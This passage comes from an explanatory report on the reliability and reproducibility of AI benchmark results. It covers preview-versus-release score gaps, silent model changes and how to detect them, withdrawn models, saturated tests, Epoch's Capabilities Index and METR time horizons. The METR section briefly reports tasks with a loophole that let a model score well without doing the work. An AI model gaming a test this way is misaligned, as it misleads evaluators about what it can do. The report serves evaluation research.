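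The harness's effect on model rankings varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the order of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where the estimate is very uncertain (the range is almost zero to 0.58). The paper recommends testing models in several harnesses if the aim is to learn about the models themselves.

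### The o3 that OpenAI tested and the o3 it sold

A published score can also come from a system that customers never get. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gave a score of 75.7%, and 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives estimated costs of $200 per puzzle for the first result and $20,000 for the second.

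OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium on the same set of puzzles. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. It could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles.

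At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize could not tell how well it did at that setting and kept the run off its leaderboard. The model got 82% of the 37 right, which looks close to the December result, but those puzzles were probably easier than average, because the first answers to arrive were more often correct than the later ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%.

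Something similar happened on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". The released model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, and that Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark and probably a different set-up. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* adds that the number of problems had changed.

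OpenAI replied that it had changed the model on purpose. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. OpenAI had also tested its own model with unusual access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. That does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but it is a reason to give Epoch's own results more weight.

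The drop on either benchmark is therefore not evidence that o3 got worse between December and April. The December and April tests used different weights and different amounts of computing on both benchmarks, and different questions on FrontierMath, so nobody can say how much of the drop each change caused. The December scores were good evidence of what OpenAI could build at great expense, but a poor guide to how the model it sold would perform.

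The problem recurred when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. On a cybersecurity test, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that it was considering restoring the lower one. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%.

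OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made the corrections to show its best estimate of how the available models perform. According to a note on the announcement, "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum is a legitimate way to show what a model can do, but the scores in one column may come from different effort settings. Picking the highest of several results also favours lucky runs.

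### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users suspect that companies make their models worse on purpose to save money. Anthropic denied this in both of its reports, writing in 2025 that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The second denial is narrower than it may sound. Anthropic intentionally lowered Claude Code's default effort after its own tests had indicated that results would be slightly worse. It had not degraded the model, and it had told users about the change, but people who never opened the settings still got worse answers.

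In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to cut costs and that its stated reason, shorter waits, was an excuse. Another objected that the company had changed the standing instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old ones. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry, which makes the cost-cutting motive plausible but doesn't show that the company acted on it.

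OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed it. Answers got worse each time the software summarised a long conversation to save space, and this was happening more often. A fault in choosing words, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

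Some switches to weaker models are company policy. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), published on a personal site, cites an OpenAI help page as stating that some ChatGPT subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before a smaller model took over. Vaughan adds that the displayed model name did not change. If so, a person who typed 200 exam questions into ChatGPT in one sitting would have tested two models without knowing it.

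Outsiders can check for changes by sending the same questions to an API at regular intervals or by studying records of their own work. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had begun to reason less and do less research before editing code. InfoQ judged that these symptoms matched the causes Anthropic later identified, though Anthropic's report did not confirm every claim. Where the harness code is public, outsiders can also find the fault themselves. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traced a problem in Codex's command-line program to a security change shipped on 1 October 2025. The problem was still there when OpenAI published its investigation on 31 October, and OpenAI fixed it only after the report in January 2026.

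Users cannot see which server handled a request, what hardware it ran on or whether a different model answered part of it. Session records can show that a model reasons less than it did a month ago, but the cause could be a new default, a programming error or new weights. A provider's motives are even harder to establish. In September 2026, The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* described a recurring complaint on the forum Hacker News that models seemed worse than a few months earlier and that nobody could prove it, because providers change what they serve without notice. A company's denial is hard to test for the same reason. Even with full access, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the error that deleted Claude's reasoning, partly because two unrelated internal experiments had kept staff from noticing it.

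## Repeating a study after the model has changed or been withdrawn

A researcher who wants to check a published result for a commercial model may find that the model's name now points to a newer snapshot, that a service that should have stayed fixed has changed unannounced, or that the provider has withdrawn the model. Researchers have found ways to detect unannounced changes and to limit the damage from withdrawals, but they disagree about how much scientists should rely on commercial models.

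### Papers that do not name the snapshot

When a model's name is an alias, later researchers can repeat a test only if they know which snapshot was behind the name at the time. Many papers leave this out. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers on language models and computer security from leading conferences of 2023 and 2024 for nine common mistakes, and found at least one in every paper. More than a fifth of the papers left it unclear exactly which model was used, and more than a fifth drew conclusions about models that might not resemble the ones tested. In their own experiments, they found that both the choice of snapshot and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) affected how well a model resisted attempts to make it break its rules.

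Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences and reran the few studies they could. One study had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages, but it did not specify which snapshot of the model it used. Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 snapshot, and the success rate never exceeded 56% in 15 runs. A different snapshot could explain the drop, but they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, so the cause remains unknown.

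In another case, the conclusion changed. The original study had found that adding certain information to the prompt improved GPT-3.5's summaries of computer code. Angermeir and colleagues could not tell which snapshot the study had used, so they chose one from January 2024. The added information still slightly improved summaries of Java code, but it made summaries of Python and PHP code worse. They suspect that the newer snapshot needs different prompts.

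Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to report the model snapshot they used, or at least the date they used the model. A date is a poor substitute because it does not let anyone run the old version. But Michaelov and colleagues point out that later readers can use it to judge when they should not expect the same behaviour.

### Detecting a change with the letter "x"

Naming the snapshot helps only if the provider leaves it unchanged. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of a dated snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this promise but could not, because too few of the studies they reran had specified a snapshot. In 2025, the standing instructions for the version of xAI's chatbot Grok deployed on the social network X were altered three times. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

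Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes, called log-probability tracking. The tester sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply. Some APIs return the token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20 of them, as logarithms. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. The probabilities contain far more information than the token. If the leading candidate's probability falls from 61% to 55%, the reply will usually be the same, but the probabilities show the change immediately.

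Since the probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, one reply is not enough. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times, and averages each candidate's log probability. If a candidate is missing from one of the replies, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that reply. Doing the same at a later date produces a second set of averages. The test statistic is the average distance between the two sets:

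S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidates, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of candidate i in the two periods.

In an invented example with three candidates, the averages are −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in June and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 in July. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the tester uses a permutation test: she mixes the June and July replies, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates S. If the model has not changed, the real division into June and July is no different from a random one. If only four of 1,000 random divisions give an S of 0.2 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

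To measure the accuracy of log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. They then compared the method with two existing ones. One compares the model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares its 50-token answers to 25 prompts. In the table, a method's accuracy is the probability that it gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

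| Method | Accuracy | Smallest share of removed weights it detected well | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Longer answers | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The overall lead over the algebra questions is small, and the margins of error overlap. The advantages in cost and in sensitivity to small changes are much larger. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. After one training step, LoRA had changed the weights only about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary fine-tuning had. The largest of the five models had only 8 billion weights, so the figures may differ for the much larger models that companies sell.

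### Four months of hourly checks

The method is so cheap that Chauvin and colleagues could use it on 189 services from ten providers, counting each model offered by each provider as one service. They sent each service an "x" every hour and compared each day's replies with the next day's. The monitoring lasted more than four months in all, though some services were monitored for less time. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. Two of these appeared in both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the number of separate changes is slightly lower.

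Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that serves such a model can still replace the weights, quantise them or change the software. On average, a service changed 0.86 times per year. If changes happen at random, a study that uses one service for six months has about a one-in-three chance of spanning at least one change.

Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate of change, they would have expected about six. The probability of finding none would be less than 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise, but it applies only to OpenAI's own API. The method flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells access to OpenAI's models.

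The absence of a warning does not rule out smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations higher than its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning, which the method could often detect in the laboratory, would probably not have met both conditions.

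Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm that the 37 changes were real. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. The researchers consider this acceptable because any lasting change in the output can affect a study.

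The main limitation of S for comparing exam scores is that it does not measure how a change affects them. In one service, the words in the replies changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. In another, a different token became the most likely reply. Neither result shows whether the model would now do better or worse on an exam. Finding out requires running the exam again, which is expensive to do continuously. DailyBench tested five models on a benchmark four times a day, but it ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running more thorough tests only when their method detects a change.

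### Tracking changes from the text alone

Only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a website that gives access to models from many providers, returned probabilities when asked. Providers can also make tracking harder, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

A newer method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. To find them, they send many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. For most services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. Later, they send the same prompts again. If a prompt that used to get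 two answers now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

A low temperature makes a prompt extremely sensitive to model updates when its two most likely output tokens are almost tied. Suppose each token has a probability of 50%, and an update changes this to 51% and 49%. At a temperature of 1, detecting this shift reliably would take about 20,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.01, the updated probabilities become 98% and 2%, and about ten answers are enough. Lowering the temperature makes an ordinary prompt less sensitive, because the model gives its most likely answer every time, both before and after the update.

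Chauvin and colleagues report that this method is about as accurate as tracking probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as the best earlier methods that use only text. They tried it on 131 services from 34 providers and easily found border inputs for most of them. But the new method gives no more information than the older method about what has changed or how much it matters.

### Open weights on other companies' servers

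Choosing an open-weight model and setting the temperature to 0, a common recommendation for repeatable results, doesn't ensure them when the model runs on someone else's servers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight open-weight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They sent each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time.

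The lower figure exaggerates the disagreement, because a sentence fails if even one of its 100 labels differs. If a model gave every sentence an unusual label 1% of the time, only 37% of sentences would pass, although 99% of the labels would agree. Still, models run on the researchers' own computers at a temperature of 0 produced the same label every time. Choosing one provider would not have solved the problem, because most of the variation for five of the eight models occurred within a provider.

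*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating each hosted model as a separate service that depends on the provider and can change over time. Providers differ in which version of the model they run, how much text they accept, how fast they answer and how reliable they are. A score for an open-weight model on a company's server therefore measures that service on the date of the test.

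### When the model is gone

Providers can withdraw models faster than researchers can publish studies of them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether models would find the same rules and conditions in a prompt when asked repeatedly. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When he tried to use the same models again on 17 August, the provider had withdrawn 10 of the 15 named in the study, including four of the eight in the main ranking. It had withdrawn three on 16 June and the other seven on 15 July.

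By comparison, Katz and colleagues released a draft of their bar exam study in March 2023 and published the final version in 2024. A study that took that long to publish and used a model from Sarkar's provider could be impossible to repeat by the time it appeared. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) had already warned that providers withdraw even stable versions after a relatively short time. Michaelov and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 snapshots from Chen and colleagues' 2023 study of changes in ChatGPT are also no longer available.

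Withdrawals can prevent researchers from correcting their own mistakes. In an earlier version of his study, Sarkar reported that he could not get usable answers from models made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. He later noticed that his program gave up after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as failed connections. Models that reason at length before answering could easily take longer than that. The provider had withdrawn the models by then, so he could not check whether this was the cause, and he retracted the finding.

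Sarkar is too pessimistic when he writes that nobody can examine the withdrawn half of his ranking again. All the models in it had open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run a copy, and a good graphics card is enough for some of the smaller ones. The provider's particular service is gone for good, including any settings that affected the results. For a closed model, the weights are unavailable too.

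### Attempts to rerun published studies

A study can be hard to repeat because of the researchers as well as the model. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, only 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. They managed to run five of the 18 studies but could not fully reproduce any of them. Two were partly reproducible, and the other three were not.

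The main reasons had little to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to be useful. Among the 18 more promising studies, six had missing files, and six did not work properly with the available versions of other software. Withdrawn models affected five, and this was the only obstacle specific to commercial language models. Some studies had several of these problems.

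The five reruns are too few to show which research practices make a study easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that naming the snapshot or comparing several models helped, but they could have detected only a very large effect. They rebuilt missing code in some cases and did not ask the original researchers for help, so a few of the failures might have been avoidable.

Some conferences award badges to papers after reviewers check their code and data, but a badge doesn't reliably show that a study can still be repeated. Angermeir and colleagues found that half the papers with a badge for reusable material no longer met the requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, reached a similar conclusion from 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They found modest improvements in recent years,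 but many papers still lacked code, clear instructions or exact version numbers.

These surveys cover only software engineering, where researchers are used to sharing code, so the results may differ in other fields. Angermeir and colleagues also looked only at studies that used OpenAI's models.

### The case against closed models in research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a closed model is suitable for only some scientific purposes. It can show that something is possible, such as passing an exam, and that result remains true after the model is withdrawn. It can also suggest solutions that people then check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof. Neither use requires running the model again.

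Other conclusions, such as how well a model performs in general, are justified only if researchers can assume that it will behave the same way next time. To compare two models, they must also know that the difference comes from the models and not from hidden instructions, filters or other parts of the surrounding systems. Closed models could meet these conditions in principle, but a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and give users good reason to trust both commitments. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this.

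They also object that closed models withhold information. In medical diagnosis, for example, a model's confidence in its answer matters. Most methods of estimating that confidence use the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, which a closed model does not reveal. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it gives may have little to do with those probabilities. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, similarly urge psychologists to prioritize open models.

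The argument is strongest for chatbots, where users control almost nothing, and weaker for an API that offers dated snapshots, adjustable settings and, in some cases, probabilities. Open weights guarantee stability only for people who run the model themselves. In the four months of hourly checks, nearly all the suspected changes were in open-weight models on company servers, and none were in the 19 services that OpenAI itself provided.

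Barrie, Palmer and Spirling made an influential case for open models in political science, where researchers often use language models to classify texts. They ran the same classification tasks repeatedly over several months. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, the language models' labels generally varied more from run to run than those of human workers recruited online. Only a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less than the humans did.

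### The case for testing several models

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of this but object to the comparison with humans. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling tested several models but only one pool of workers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that a fair comparison would also include several pools of workers, such as new research assistants each month, whose labels might vary just as much. They also think the critics often expect more of language models than of established methods. Two trained people can label the same text differently, and one person may label it differently a year later. The official answers in ten widely used test sets were wrong at least 3.3% of the time on average.

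Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore propose that researchers run a model many times and test whether a later attempt produces the same distribution of results, rather than identical output. Researchers should then check whether the conclusion also holds with other models, because a finding that depends on one model is fragile even if everyone can reproduce it exactly.

The first part of this standard is harder to apply than it sounds, because a noisy result can pass too easily and a stable one can fail over a difference of no practical importance. Angermeir and colleagues used a similar standard, counting an original result as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their reruns. In a study of security flaws in code, the reruns ranged from 53.1% to 81.5%, so one original figure of 75.2% counted as reproducible, but 55% would have too. In a study of computer logs, the reruns varied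 so little that an original score of 0.968 fell just outside their range of 0.971 to 0.990 and counted as a failure.

Repeating a study with other models can reveal problems that an exact repetition with the same model would miss. Economists have asked language models to rate how strongly AI could affect different occupations, then used the ratings to study employment. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* repeated the usual procedure with three leading models. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. An estimated county-level effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's.

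The appropriate standard depends on what the study claims. If the claim is about occupations or party manifestos, the language model is only a measuring instrument, and a good result should not depend on which model the researcher used. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera are right that agreement between models matters more than exact repetition in these cases. But if the claim is that GPT-4 scored 76% on an exam, or that its June snapshot was worse than its March snapshot, results from another model cannot confirm or refute it, so checking it requires access to the same model. Comparisons between releases usually make claims of this second kind.

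Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, since models can share the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of model could reverse the sign of a statistical relationship in their own data. They recommend having experts label part of the material and using those labels to correct the analysis. This removes the bias but makes the estimates less precise, and combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision. They also want open-weight models to be at the centre of research, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem.

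### What researchers can do

Using a dated snapshot is the easiest precaution. It costs nothing extra and avoids the problem of an alias switching to a different model during a study. The provider can still withdraw the snapshot, and the precaution works only if the provider keeps the snapshot fixed. If the service returns probabilities, researchers can spend a few cents a year to check whether the snapshot has changed.

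Saving every raw answer protects against more problems. Sarkar had kept 293 of the models' original outputs, so he could still recalculate his results and look for errors after the models were gone. He could also answer a new question, whether the structures the models found were correct. On average, the models had found 86% of the rules and conditions marked in the prompts. If he had kept only summary tables, he writes, nobody could have tested half of his paper. But researchers cannot learn from saved answers what the model would have said to a different prompt, or whether a second run would have given the same score.

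Researchers can estimate that variation by repeating the test while the model is still available. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling recommend doing this over time and reporting how much the answers differ. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) followed the advice with Google's Gemini Flash, which rated emotions in videos on a scale from 1 to 9. For a sample of the videos, the ratings had an average standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. This suggests that the ratings were stable during the study, but it doesn't show how a later version would rate the same videos.

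Studies that use a language model as an instrument can add an open-weight model, which later researchers can still run if the original changes or is withdrawn. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to identify uncivil posts by politicians, then trained and released an open model for the same task. On 1,695 posts that people had labelled, GPT-4.1 scored 0.835 and the open model 0.796 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers repeated their main analysis with the open model, the effects were smaller but stayed in the same order. Others can therefore check the general pattern without GPT-4.1, but not the exact size of the effects.

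An open model need not be much worse than a commercial one if the task is narrow. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 labelled examples can produce excellent results. This is useful to the many researchers who only need reliable labels, but it is little help to those assessing a particular commercial model.

Keeping a copy of the weights is the most complete remedy. Developers can update or remove even open-weight models, so a link to the original page may not be enough. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if space and the licence allow, to store a copy they can share. Evertz and colleagues add that researchers should report the level of quantisation.

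Even the same weights can give different answers on different hardware or software. For its open-weight models, *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* therefore also fixed the software environment and how requests were grouped. Controlling these conditions takes time, equipment and technical knowledge, and the largest models need more hardware than many university departments have. It is also impossible for closed models unless the company cooperates.

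All researchers can improve their reporting, and many papers omit basic details. Of the 85 software engineering papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 50 reported their prompts, 29 reported the temperature, and eight did not name the model. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) is one recent attempt to agree on what every paper should include.

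## Tracking progress when tests become too easy and results age

Even a researcher who has saved the weights, the prompts and every raw answer may be unable to compare a new model with an old one. If the new model gets nearly every question right, its score no longer shows how much better it is. Testers then have to use harder questions, which the old model may never have attempted. The two main ways of putting such results on a common scale are much better at tracking years of progress than at comparing releases a few weeks apart.

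### What is left near the top of a test

When models score above 90%, many of the marks they lose come from flaws in the test. Some official answers are wrong, and some questions have two defensible answers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the official answers in ten widely used test sets were wrong. At a rate of 3.3%, faulty questions account for about three of the 32 marks in 100 lost by a model that gets 70% of the sound questions right, and about three of the four lost by a model that gets 99% of them right.

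Equal scores can therefore hide unequal models. If a share f of the questions have a wrong official answer, a model's score is

score = (1 − f) × a + f × g

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and g is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. With f at 3.3%, a model that gets 99% of the sound questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 95.7%. A model that gets only 97% right but matches the wrong key 60% of the time scores 95.8%. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes, yet it comes out slightly ahead. It might match the key because it shares a common misconception with the person who wrote the question, or because it saw the official answers in training.

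Even specialists write many faulty questions. In January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, removed 15 of its 170 research and software tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, together about a third of the set (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or a loophole that let a model score well without doing the work.

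Benchmarks can saturate quickly, as Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath did. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The score rose by 53 points in nine months but can rise by at most six more, however much better the next models are.

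### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics used in designing exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

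C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. It is steeper for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard than for one that mixes easy and hard questions.

An invented example shows how this method compares models that never took the same test. Two tests each have a slope of 1. Model A took only the first and model C took only the second, and each scored 50%. Model B took both, scoring 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%, B is one unit more capable than A and one unit less capable than C. C is therefore two units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that it would score σ(2), or 88%, on the first test.

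The real data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those give too little overlap. A program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

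On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of ten points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. The same gap in capability therefore produces a difference of 62 points on the harder test.

Inverting σ in the formula converts each FrontierMath score into a position on the capability scale, in units that depend on the benchmark's slope. The scores of 2%, 40.7% and 94% become −3.9, −0.4 and 2.8. On this scale, models improved by about 3.5 units in 2025 and 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026, a fairly steady pace. But Epoch AI gives an alternative starting score of 24%, which includes o3. From 24%, the 2025 gain was only 0.8 units, and progress seems to have sped up dramatically in 2026. OpenAI's released version of o3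 scored about 10%, so neither starting point is clearly right.

Near the top of a test, small errors in a score become large errors in estimated capability. Going from 94% to 97% raises the estimate as much as going from 50% to about 67%. If the answer key is wrong on even three questions in 100, the formula will noticeably underestimate an almost perfect model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that faults in a test can keep scores below 100%. They also think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

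The method's strongest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false but use it because it is simple. Their predictions were good for benchmarks with many results, but Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Lee found another such case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026). GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the public index, which uses larger numbers than the original scale, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on programming alone.

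Other problems with test scores also affect the index. Many of the results come from outside sources, which often test different models in different harnesses. Because the program estimates everything together, a new result can change a model's estimated capability even if nobody has retested that model. A two-point difference on the index may reflect the mix of benchmarks more than a difference between the models.

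### Task length as a yardstick

METR's 50% time horizon measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives the example of a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spent working, and the model might have finished or failed in minutes.

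METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation begins by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as σ, to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and k shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. In an invented example with a horizon of four hours and a k of 1, the model has an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks is far from reliable on them.

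METR can estimate the horizon without tasks of exactly that length because it fits the curve to all the results. But the estimate is precise only if the set contains enough tasks that the model fails. To measure the uncertainty, METR draws random samples from its groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the model's attempts, and fits the curve again for each sample. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the set. For Claude Opus 4.5, the January 2026 revision gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

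The range was much wider for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally. The model had nearly saturated the task set, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Long tasks are also the least carefully timed. In the January 2026 set, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and those tasks might soon become too easy for models as well.

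With so few long tasks, the results depend more on the method of analysis. In early 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Its estimates for older models, whose horizons lie well within the range of the tasks, changed less.

### Growth of a fifth per month

METR's latest results include new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

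If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. It increases by about 21% in one month and 78% in three, slightly more than triples in six, and grows tenfold in a year. If one company releases a model a month after its competitor, the later model should have a horizon about a fifth longer even if both companies are equally good. This difference is much smaller than the error range for any single model.

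The rate of 21% a month describes the average progress of leading models, so a given release may improve by more or less than that for each month since the last one.

### Joining horizons from different task sets

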